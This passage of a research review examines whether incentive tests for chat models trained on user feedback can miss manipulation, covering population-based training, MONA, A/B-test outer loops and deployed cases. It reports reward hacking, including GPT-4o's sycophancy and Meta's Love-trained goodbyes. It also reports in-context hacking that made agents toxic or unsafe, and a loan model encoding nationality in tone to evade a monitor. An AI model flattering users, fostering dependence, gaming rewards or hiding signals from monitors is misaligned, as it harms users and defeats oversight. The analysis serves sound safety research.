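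Whether a longer horizon encourages or discourages exploitation may therefore depend on what the company trains on. The warm style loses its advantage over time if the company trains on ratings, but attachment might increase that advantage every week if it trains on return visits. The trial can't settle this, because everyone had to talk to the model daily, so the researchers couldn't observe who would have come back by choice.

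Sometimes the ratings don't fall. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had people discuss personal dilemmas with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o in 12 sessions over three weeks. The study had 1,364 participants, including a group with no chatbot. The sycophantic version kept its lead in ratings of helpfulness and of how good people felt afterwards. People also felt increasingly understood by it, even though the researchers erased its memory after every conversation.

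But people who used the sycophantic version ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they didn't spend less time with others. The effect is small and came from an exploratory measure, but a longer horizon wouldn't reveal this kind of harm, because users rating a chatbot aren't asked about their friendships. Training a model on the session ratings would still have rewarded sycophancy.

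### Does long use change people's lives?

A model can benefit from changing its users only if they do change, and the evidence on that is mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Those who used it longer each day finished the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so feeling lonelier during the month might have led them to use it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues warn that the average changes over the month could have come from holidays or the season.

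A smaller trial, reported in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), did have such a group. Researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days, and found no overall effect of the companion on loneliness, social health or relationships.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, reversed the usual design by paying 625 people who already used ChatGPT, mostly for practical tasks, to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group saw more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations.

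The reduction was larger among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer, while the time they spent on it each day made no detectable difference. This could mean that some effects build up over months, in which case a four-week trial with new users would miss them. The comparison can't establish this, because people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ in other ways. Dropout was also uneven, with 26% of the one-day group missing from the final survey compared with 14% of the two-week group.

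The only studies of longer periods are observational. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. People who had used it for companionship later used it more intensively. Sustained use was associated with lower well-being, mainly because those users spent less time with other people, though unhappiness may also keep people using the service.

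The averages probably hide large differences between users. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode for three months. A small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges. If long use mainly changes these people, there could be a strong incentive to exploit them even when the average effect is near zero.

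None of these researchers trained a model on their participants' reactions. Their studies help estimate how quickly people change, which an experimenter needs to know to build a realistic test, but they don't show whether a model would learn to cause that change.

### Long conversations and loops that need no training

The number of turns matters even for a model that has stopped learning. In a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows, according to the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*. OpenAI's example was a model that correctly suggests a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages over a long time, gives an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive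 conversations* (2026), the company announced updates meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that emerges gradually.

A model whose safeguards weaken during a long conversation isn't gaming feedback, since it may gain nothing by it. But a one-turn or two-turn test examines the model when its safeguards are strongest. If they weaken later, training on real conversations will start with more harmful replies to reinforce than the test did. The ten-turn runs of Williams and colleagues don't fill this gap, because the training was too unstable to learn much from them.

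A model can also start to optimize for a score during use, without any change to its weights. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, calls this in-context reward hacking. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote Twitter posts and repeatedly revised them using feedback on engagement. As the rounds continued, the posts became more engaging but also more toxic. Telling the model to avoid toxic posts did not eliminate the problem, and among the Claude 3 models, it was worse in the larger ones.

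In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used software tools that sometimes returned errors. The models got better at working around the errors, but the more errors they tried to get past, the more unsafe actions they took.

A chatbot with saved memories could produce a similar loop. Suppose it records that a user responded warmly to encouragement, reads that note at the next session and encourages them more. After twenty sessions it might behave quite differently with that user, even though its weights haven't changed since it passed the test. Pan recommends evaluating models over more cycles of feedback, with more types of loop and deliberately added unusual events. For a chat test, this means running the finished model with the same simulated user for many sessions with its memory on.

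### When the next model learns from changed users

Retraining can turn small changes in people into large changes in a model, even if training only optimizes for the next reply. Suppose 45% of users prefer reassurance to candour, and training produces whichever style the majority prefers. A test on this population produces a candid model, which passes. But if months of using the current, fairly reassuring product lead another 10% of users to prefer reassurance, the share rises to 55%, and the same training method produces a model that reassures everyone. The test result was correct for the users it included, but the product had changed users' preferences by the next round of training.

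Regular retraining doesn't necessarily correct this. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a system has already changed what someone wants, asking them again may only confirm the new preference. For example, once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

The dependence example has the same weakness. A myopic learner wouldn't make a new user dependent, because 0.4 is less than 0.6. But suppose an earlier model or a rival product has already made the user dependent, and that user now gives 0.7 to a model that encourages reliance and only 0.5 to one that encourages independence. Encouraging reliance then earns more reward immediately. Short horizons therefore discourage a model from giving up immediate reward to change users, but they don't protect users who have already been changed. A company can also lengthen the horizon by choosing between versions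 based on how many users return a month later, even if each training update is based only on short-term reward.

The table shows how far the main studies extend on each horizon.

| Study | Within a conversation | With the same person | Retraining on changed users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 1 or 2 turns, up to 10 in exploratory runs | 1 session | No |
| Pan | Repeated feedback during a task | Not studied | No |
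| Ibrahim and colleagues | 7 to 20 turns | 12 sessions in 3 weeks | No |
| Kirk and colleagues | 5 to 10 minutes | 20 sessions in 4 weeks | No |
| Fang and colleagues | At least 5 minutes | 28 days | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Ordinary use | 2-week break and a follow-up 2 weeks later | No |
| Phang and colleagues (usage data) | Ordinary use | 3 months | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | Ordinary use | 2 surveys about a year apart | No |

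None of these studies follows the same people while successive models learn from their feedback, with a comparison group whose model stays fixed. That experiment would take months and would expose participants to whatever the model learned.

An experimenter can imitate parts of a long relationship with simulated users. The easiest step is to start some conversations with users who already depend on the model, which shows in one session whether feeding dependence earns higher ratings. If the experimenter also measures how new users rate the first few attempts to create dependence, they can calculate the break-even point without simulating every session. This works only for kinds of influence that somebody has thought of in advance.

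To study retraining, the experimenter can carry the same simulated users from one round to the next, along with a record of what each has come to believe and expect. An identical population that never meets the model should run alongside, because people's preferences change anyway. Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how preferences change with the system and how they would have changed without it. How fast the simulated users change would have to be estimated from studies of real people, and no participant in the randomised trials here used a chatbot for more than four weeks.

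## Does a pass certify the learning algorithm, the environment or neither?

Krueger and colleagues varied the algorithm and the environment separately in their experiments, and found that changing either could turn a pass into a fail. So if a model passes a test with returning users and many sessions, its developer can't assume that models trained with the same method would pass in other products, or that models trained with other methods would pass in the same setting.

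### One environment, two algorithms

In both unit tests, ordinary gradient descent almost always passed, while population-based training often failed when the population was large and copying was frequent. The incentive to shift the environments was present even when gradient descent passed, so those passes didn't show that the environments were safe.

Krueger and colleagues expected large populations to fail more often, because they are more likely to contain an unusual learner for the outer loop to copy. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent starts with a random chance of defecting, drawn from a distribution that puts about 1.4% of agents below 10%. A population of 10 has a 13% chance of including such an agent, one of 100 has a 76% chance, and one of 1,000 almost certainly includes several. Frequent copying matters because the inner loop makes every agent more likely to defect between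 rounds of copying, and shorter intervals give the outer loop more chances to counteract this.

One of the two mechanisms proposed for the failures is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale than the gradient updates. It scores each agent on its reward at the last step of an interval, when an agent that has cooperated throughout receives 0 and one that has defected throughout receives −1/2. Each gradient update favours defection, but the outer loop's copying favours agents whose earlier moves raised their reward at that last step.

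This can't explain why agents also cooperated when copying took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues explain those cases by a correlation between an agent's current action and its situation. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, so its reward tends to be higher. Their example has five cooperating agents and no inner loop, and one agent suddenly switches to defecting. They work through the first two steps, and the later rows of this table continue under the same rules.

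| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Effect of the copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a defector |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of agent 2, so it still defects |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 becomes a copy of another cooperator |
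| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 becomes a cooperator |

Defecting earns +1/2 only straight after cooperating. It therefore spreads to one more agent and then loses to the three that never stopped cooperating.

The researchers ran two further algorithms to check that each mechanism could cause failures without the other. An outer loop that maximised the total reward over each interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step, as the timescale explanation predicts. The myopic Q-learning runs described earlier had no outer loop but could still pick up the correlation, and some of them failed. Removing the outer loop therefore removes only one of the ways a supposedly myopic learner can fail.

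### One remedy, two environments

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy called context swapping, which trains N learners in N copies of the environment and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward now to improve its environment, the next learner to arrive there gets the benefit. The outer loop compares the learners with one another, so a cooperator falls behind by helping a competitor. When there are more learners than steps in an interval, the outer loop acts before any learner returns to a copy it has already visited. The method also assumes that the copies don't affect one another.

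In both unit tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop, and it stopped the Q-learning failures altogether. The exceptions were small populations with short intervals between copying. With 10 learners and copying after every step, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. That counts as a pass, because an agent fails only if it cooperates more often than it defects. A report of only passes and fails would therefore have left out this exception.

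The remedy made no significant difference in the toy news site. The recommender there is a small neural network that learns to predict which type of article each visitor will click. The chance that the next visitor is of a given type is proportional to e^loyalty. After each visit, the program updates that type of user as follows:

new loyalty = old loyalty + 0.03 × interest in the top article

new interest in the top article's topic = old interest + 0.003, after which the program rescales all of that type's interests

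Small differences in loyalty can therefore compound. If a type's interest in the top article stays close to 1, the maximum, 100 visits add about 3 to its loyalty and multiply its chance of visiting, relative to that of a type whose loyalty hasn't changed, by about 20. After a few hundred steps, the audience usually consisted almost entirely of one type.

The experimenters compared 20 pairs of trials with matching random seeds. In each trial 20 recommenders learned side by side, and in one trial of each pair the outer loop copied the most accurate ones every ten steps. Recommenders in the outer-loop trials became accurate sooner. Their audiences and their users' interests also changed faster, and the interests ended up further from where they had started. Adding context swapping to the outer loop did not noticeably slow or limit these changes. Context swapping mainly made learning harder for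 recommenders without an outer loop.

Krueger and colleagues believe that context swapping doesn't suit this environment. All 20 copies of the site start with the same users, but the copies diverge over time. The same type of user might come to prefer sport in one copy and politics in another, and a recommender whose only input is the user's type would then need to make different predictions for that type in different copies. The prisoner's dilemma doesn't have this problem, because the best policy is the same in every copy.

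A developer who had tested population-based training with context swapping only on the unit tests could have reported a pass. Using the same combination on the news site, the developer would then have shifted readers about as much as without context swapping. The news site is a crude model, and the outer loop's effect there depended on a fairly even initial mix of users and on the audience changing faster than individual interests. But one counterexample is enough to show that an algorithm's pass in one environment need not carry over to another.

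### What would justify a claim about the algorithm?

Testing an algorithm in more environments helps, but passing in all of them doesn't guarantee that it will pass in a new one. A general claim also needs a reason to expect the algorithm to ignore opportunities to influence users wherever they arise.

The simplest such reason is that no information about the learner's effects can reach its training. If a developer trains a model once, on ratings collected before that model existed, nothing the model later does to its users can change those ratings. It may still learn manipulative habits that were rated highly in the old data, but training can't reward it for the changes it causes. This protection disappears if the developer retrains on ratings from the model's own users, or trains several models this way and keeps the one that users return to most.

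A more ambitious approach comes from Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, whose title is short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action at step i to maximise the rewards from that step on:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA considers only the current step, but adds an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be later:

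immediate reward + approval

A chat model trained in the ordinary way could learn to use its reply at turn 3 to make the user easier to please, because doing so improves the ratings at turn 10. With MONA, those later ratings don't count towards the reply at turn 3. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as useful at the time.

Farquhar and colleagues prove a theorem about this difference using a causal influence diagram, which shows the agent's decisions, what they affect and the rewards, with arrows from cause to effect. An agent can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to a reward that counts for the decision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through all later states of the environment, but in MONA they stop at the current step because later rewards don't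 count for the current decision.

Their experiments are consistent with the theorem. In one, a model first rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the first step. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to convey nationality through its tone, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA didn't do this in any of five runs, and scored about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

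The hidden signals returned when the researchers changed where the approval came from. They let a frozen copy of the model make the loan decision and used its result as the approval, instead of asking an overseer whether the rewritten text looked good. Training was still myopic, but the immediate reward now contained information about a later outcome. The same could happen in chat if the approval were a prediction, learned from real users, of whether someone will return next week. A myopic learner could then pick up habits that bring people back by making them dependent.

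Even when the approval is sound, MONA doesn't address exploits that need only one step. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example, and most of the gaming in Williams and colleagues' experiments takes only one step. The model also has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval. The theorem doesn't rule out long-term exploits either, since the first step of one might happen to look good immediately. Farquhar and colleagues think it much less dangerous for a model to stumble on such an exploit than for training to search for one.

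The theorem also covers only a single learner with no outer loop. The agents of Krueger and colleagues were myopic in the same way, and population-based training still led many of them to cooperate. If a company trained several models with MONA and released the one whose users came back most often a month later, the theorem would hold for every update within each model's training but not for the process as a whole. Neither team tested MONA with this kind of selection. A developer's claim about the algorithm has to cover everything that determines which model people end up using.

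### What would justify a claim about the environment?

The claim that an environment gives no incentive to influence users must hold for every learner, including those far more capable or far-sighted than the one tested. Passes by weak or myopic learners are therefore poor evidence for it.

One way to support the claim is to analyse the environment's causes and effects. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) showed how to read from a diagram which things an agent could have an incentive to control. For a returning user, the relevant path runs from the model's reply, through the user's reliance on the model, to a later rating. If a test has no such path, as in one-turn conversations with a new user each time, no learner can gain later ratings by making users reliant, whatever the training method.

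But the diagram can't rule out ordinary feedback gaming. Every rating depends on the impression the reply makes on the user, so a path always runs from the reply, through that impression, to the reward. A developer could remove that path only by ignoring what users think.

A path in the diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. In the prediction test of Krueger and colleagues, the diagram is the same whether σ² is 0.2 or 1, but guessing above 0.5 raises the score only when σ² exceeds 0.25. The experimenter therefore has to work out or measure whether using the path raises the score.

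*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) later pointed out that the original definition overstated an agent's incentives by counting things it could never feasibly bring about. *Agent Incentives* (2021) showed that two diagrams can fit the same probabilities but imply different incentives, because only one has the right causes. A company therefore can't derive a reliable diagram from its chat logs alone. If people who rely on the model give higher ratings, the diagram has to show whether reliance raises ratings or satisfied people come to rely on the model, and an experiment may be the only way to find out.

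Everitt and colleagues also note that different training methods can produce different diagrams for the same task. MONA, for example, changes which rewards count for a decision but not how users behave. A diagram meant to certify the environment for any learner must therefore include every later reward that some learner might optimise, and any measurement that could influence which version the company keeps.

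Carroll and colleagues define an incentive for influence without mentioning a learning algorithm. The incentive exists if every optimal policy influences people's preferences, so finding one optimal policy that doesn't is enough to rule it out. A learner might still settle on another policy that scores equally well and does change people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues similarly point out that removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't forbid it, so it may still happen by accident.

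When language models play the users, nobody can calculate the optimal policy, so the experimenter has to search for exploits. The search should use the strongest learner available rather than the candidate. This might be a model without safety training that is rewarded for ratings given many sessions later and supplied with a list of manipulative tactics to try. If it finds a tactic that beats honest help, the claim about the environment is false, whatever the candidate did. If it finds nothing, the claim becomes more plausible, but how much more depends on how thorough the search was.

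### Crossing algorithms with environments

An experimenter can separate these explanations by running two algorithms in two versions of the same environment. One algorithm is the candidate, and the other should be one that has revealed this kind of incentive elsewhere, such as a learner with an outer loop. The channel of influence is open in one version of the environment, so that the model's changes to a user carry over into later sessions, and closed in the other.

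The experimenter could close the channel by starting each session with the level of reliance that a user in a separate run had reached. The model would still meet a similar mix of reliant and independent users, but it couldn't benefit from making anyone reliant. In the prisoner's dilemma, the experimenter could replace the agent's previous move with a coin toss.

The experimenter then counts how often the model encourages dependence in users who aren't yet dependent. In the example from the previous section, encouraging dependence lowers the immediate rating from 0.6 to 0.4, so it makes sense only if the model receives the later gains. Counting dependent users would not work, because the model's behavior no longer affects their number when the channel is closed.

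| Candidate, open | Candidate, closed | Revealing algorithm, open | Revealing algorithm, closed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | High | Low | The incentive is present and learnable, and the candidate did not pursue it here. This is the most informative pass. |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | The pass gives no evidence about the candidate. There may be no incentive, both learners may be too weak, or the measure may miss the behaviour. |
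| High | Low | High | Low | The candidate fails, and the open channel is the reason. |
| High | Low | Low | Low | The candidate fails, and the other algorithm was a poor choice of control for this environment. |
| Low | Low | High | High | The other algorithm encourages dependence for a different reason, so its result doesn't show that the channel matters. |
| High | High | Either | Either | The candidate encourages dependence even when it can't benefit later. The cause may be an old habit, an immediate reward or a channel that wasn't fully closed. |

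Real results will rarely be as clear as "high" and "low". Suppose the revealing algorithm encourages dependence in 31% of suitable conversations with the channel open and 6% with it closed, while the candidate does so in 6% and 5%. Opening the channel adds 25 percentage points for the revealing algorithm and 1 for the candidate. The experimenter can use the variation between repeated runs to judge whether the candidate's increase is more than chance.

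Krueger and colleagues came close to this design. They ran learners with and without an outer loop while the channel was open, and used context swapping to try to stop learners from benefiting from their own influence. Under swapping, the outer loop's effect mostly disappeared in the unit tests but remained in the news site, so swapping didn't close the channel there.

Even the first row of the table doesn't establish that the candidate is safe in general. The candidate may have hidden the incentive, or it may have learned more slowly than the other algorithm. Training the candidate for longer, and also testing it on a positive control that is about as hard to learn, would help to separate these possibilities. Without the revealing algorithm, though, the experimenter couldn't tell the first row from the second. Most small tests with only the candidate's good behaviour as a result would leave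 that ambiguity.

### The outer loop around a deployed model

When a company tests only the step that updates a model's weights, it leaves out much of its training process. Staff also try different reward weights, save several checkpoints (copies of the model from different points in training), compare versions in A/B tests and release the one with the best results. These choices form an outer loop, and they can depend on effects that no single weight update takes into account.

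*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a model for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model receives a fixed, partly finished conversation, and training optimises only its next reply. A small test that copied this stage would have a very short horizon.

Meta also compared versions of the model in seven-day A/B tests with randomly assigned users. The measures included engagement breadth, the average share of the week that users were active, and engagement depth, how much the active users engaged. If a reply on Monday brings someone back on Thursday, the Thursday visit adds nothing directly to the reward for that reply, but it raises the test score of the version that wrote it.

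These tests also affected how later versions were trained, so the outer loop involved choosing training methods and data as well as finished models. Nie and colleagues adopted a different reinforcement learning method after it raised engagement breadth by 1.52% in an A/B test. In another comparison, training on conversations from the latest model's users gave 10.6% more engagement depth than training on conversations from older versions.

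An outer loop of this sort can favour a model that changes what users do, even if nobody has trained it to. The writing model from Li's worked example, described earlier, has a newer rival. The two do equally well on routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model's first replies are so good that most of its users go on to ask for something difficult. On the second request, it succeeds 72.2% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the old model, because the old model's users mostly stick to routine work.

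The gap of 11.1 percentage points has two parts. The new model would do 4.4 points better than the old one on the old model's mix of requests, but the change in what its users ask for lowers its score by 15.6 points. A developer who ran an A/B test that counted only successful replies would therefore choose the old model, which is worse but scores higher because it discourages people from attempting harder tasks. The developer could identify the better model with a benchmark that gave both the same requests. Running both tests would show whether a version scored higher because it gave better replies or because it changed the requests.

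A company's A/B testing of chat models clearly resembles population-based training. Several versions interact with people, the company scores them on results that include their effects on those people, and the winner shapes the next round. If the analogy holds, a model might pass a test of its weight updates and still come out of a process that selects for influence. But engagement can also rise because replies are more useful or more entertaining, and the experiments with toy agents don't show how often A/B tests select for something worse.

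The analogy is also weak because companies compare far fewer versions. If versions vary randomly along a bell curve and the company measures them perfectly, the best of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten and 3.24 for the best of 1,000. The prisoner's dilemma agents needed large populations and frequent copying to fail, so a company that compares two versions every few weeks may put much less pressure on its models. But a language model has many more ways to influence someone than an agent with two moves, so the number of versions needed to produce the same failure is unknown.

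Population-based training copies a successful learner's weights exactly, whereas the process Nie and colleagues describe at Meta starts each version from the same Llama 3.1 model and carries over mainly conversations, reward models and decisions about how to train. A subtle way of influencing people might be lost between versions. But if users' responses to it enter the new training data, the inner loop could produce it again and strengthen it.

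People also make the final choice, and they can reject a winner. Meta released only models that had passed automated safety checks and a review by testers who tried to make them misbehave. But people can also approve a popular version they should have stopped, as OpenAI did when it released an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Reviewers may also miss some problems, because a version that makes people slightly more dependent over a week may look harmless in any single conversation.

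Sometimes the outer loop corrects the inner one. A reward model trained on user traffic scored the replies of Meta's twelfth version above those of the previous version 70.7% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal data did so only 43.7% of the time. In the A/B test, engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The test revealed that the twelfth version had learned to score well on the first reward model without engaging people more. But an A/B test based on engagement can catch only exploits that reduce engagement.

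Automation could strengthen the likeness to population-based training. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes a system that adjusts a commercial platform's strategies using the results of live A/B tests. In five rounds over 8 days, it raised sales more than human experts did in ten rounds over 14 days, though each round took slightly longer (about 1.6 days against 1.4). Its second strategy raised sales but worsened every measure meant to protect the rest of the platform, and later rounds recovered those losses. The system wasn't training a chat model, but an automated outer loop for chat would likewise depend on somebody having included a measure of harm to users.

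Context swapping suggests a partial safeguard, which is to assign versions at random for each conversation. When each user stays with one version for the whole week, a version that makes people dependent on Monday gets the benefit of their extra visits. Under random assignment, part of that benefit would go to competing versions. But the company would also lose information about good long-term effects, such as users learning to write better requests. The news site result is another reason for caution, because swapping did little there once users' interests had diverged.

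A developer can also add a small outer loop to the test. The developer could train ten copies of the model with different reward weights, give each its own group of returning simulated users, select the copy whose users come back most often, and use its settings and conversations to train the next ten. A second series would be the same except that the copy is selected at random. If the models in the first series encourage more dependence than those in the second, selection is responsible, because both series used the same training method and number of rounds. If the two series don't differ, the developer can increase the number of copies or select more often, the two changes that led the prisoner's dilemma agents to fail.

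## What happened when deployed models were trained on user feedback?

OpenAI, Meta and Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, have each described training a live model on its users' reactions. In all three cases the model picked up habits its developers didn't want. None of the companies is known to have run a simulated-user incentive test first, so we can't estimate from these cases how often a pass would be a false negative, but we can see which exploits appeared with real people and whether other checks gave any warning. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, which chose what to publish.

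### OpenAI's thumbs-up reward

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

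An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering reply scores 0.3 lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, flattery earns more when

0.5w > 0.3(1 − w)

which means that w must exceed 0.375. Let w start at 0.30. Raising it to 0.35 leaves honesty ahead. Honesty also stays ahead if w remains at 0.30 and a better memory makes flattery more personal, increasing its advantage in ratings from 0.5 to 0.6, because the threshold falls only to 0.333. With both changes, w is 0.35 and the threshold is 0.333, so training favours flattery. A developer who ran an incentive test on each change separately would get two passes and then release a model that flatters everyone.

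Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users in its A/B test seemed to like the new model. But some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process. It decided that the users' positive response outweighed the testers' impressions.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a fuller account of that decision in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many candidate versions and used tests of intelligence and safety to narrow them to a handful. A version known internally as HH stood out in the A/B tests. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought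 HH was too eager to validate people and to keep them talking.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because one of its measures was users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the model had just been trained on. Those ratings should improve whether the model learned to help users or to flatter them. Daily return visits are a separate measure, but flattery could plausibly increase those too.

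Another weakness was that an A/B test compares a new version only with the current one, which may already be sycophantic. After withdrawing HH, OpenAI restored GG, a version from late March that it described as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic. If each update flatters users slightly more than the last and they like each one slightly better, every A/B test will favour the new version. Also comparing each candidate with a fixed older model would make this gradual change easier to see.

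People complained almost immediately after the update reached everyone. When a user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the model replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

The public hated a model that test users had liked. The people who complained loudest may have been unusual, or flattery may please people in one reply but annoy them over fifty. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, supports something like the second explanation. It says the company focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Kirk and colleagues found a similar pattern, though their participants tired of the warmer models over a month rather than a weekend.

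The cause is also less certain than people usually say. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that staff who examined HH concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, whereas OpenAI blamed the combination of changes. Neither account includes a comparison in which OpenAI removed one change and kept the others. To learn how each change affects the others, OpenAI would have to train a model with each of the eight possible combinations of the three changes.

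A small incentive test could plausibly have caught the sycophancy, since flattery takes only one turn and a model can learn it in small steps. But the developer would have had to run the test with the final mix of reward signals. Training on ratings alone would have overstated the danger by leaving out the signal that discouraged sycophancy, and training with the earlier mix would have understated it.

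### Meta's three doses

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better controlled experiment on Meta's general chatbot, Meta AI. Users can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart emoji, which Meta calls a Love reaction. The researchers preferred this signal to the thumbs-up partly because it predicted retention better. An increase of 10 percentage points in the share of replies a new user loved on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for the same increase in thumbs-ups. People who already like a product are probably more likely both to react to its replies and to keep using it, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people stay.

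They trained a reward model, P[Love], to predict the probability that a reply would get a Love reaction. They raised the share of Love reactions in its million training examples to 10%, about a hundred times their real frequency. They then trained three chat models with 70 billion parameters, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and varied only the weight on P[Love]. Each model answered at least a million prompts from real users in an A/B test.

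| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in real Love reactions | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Visible reward hacking, as judged by the researchers | No | No | Yes |

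The percentage gains are small in absolute terms. In a million prompts, the baseline got about 1,000 Love reactions, the moderate model 1,097 and the aggressive one 1,280. The 95% confidence intervals for the gains are less than 1% to almost 19% for the moderate model and 19% to 37% for the aggressive one.

The reward hacking consisted of closings such as "Bye! Sending Love!". People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" in the training data were about twice as likely as average to receive one, so the Love-trained models learned to end conversations. Both asked roughly half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The aggressive model sometimes said goodbye at every turn, for instance to someone who kept typing gibberish.

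Han and colleagues recorded visible reward hacking only in the aggressive model (weight 0.3), because the moderate one (weight 0.1) didn't repeat its goodbyes. But the moderate model's use of "bye" had nearly tripled, rising by 1.28 of the 2.08 percentage points that it rose in the aggressive model. An experimenter who looked for repeated goodbyes would pass the moderate model and conclude that hacking began somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3, while one who counted the word would fail it and see hacking at the lowest weight tested.

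Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the extra Love reactions. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, adding the word to another 2.08% of replies should raise the overall rate by about 2%, but the aggressive model gained 28%. The researchers found the main visible change was a more cheerful, bubbly tone. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

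Whether that tone counts as gaming is debatable. The helpfulness score comes from a model of expert annotators' preferences, and a difference of 0.25 on its scale corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's reply about 56% of the time, which is a real but modest loss. Han and colleagues began from the view that annotators may not share ordinary users' priorities. If so, part of the loss could be a difference in taste. The repeated goodbyes are harder to defend because they end conversations that users are still trying to have.

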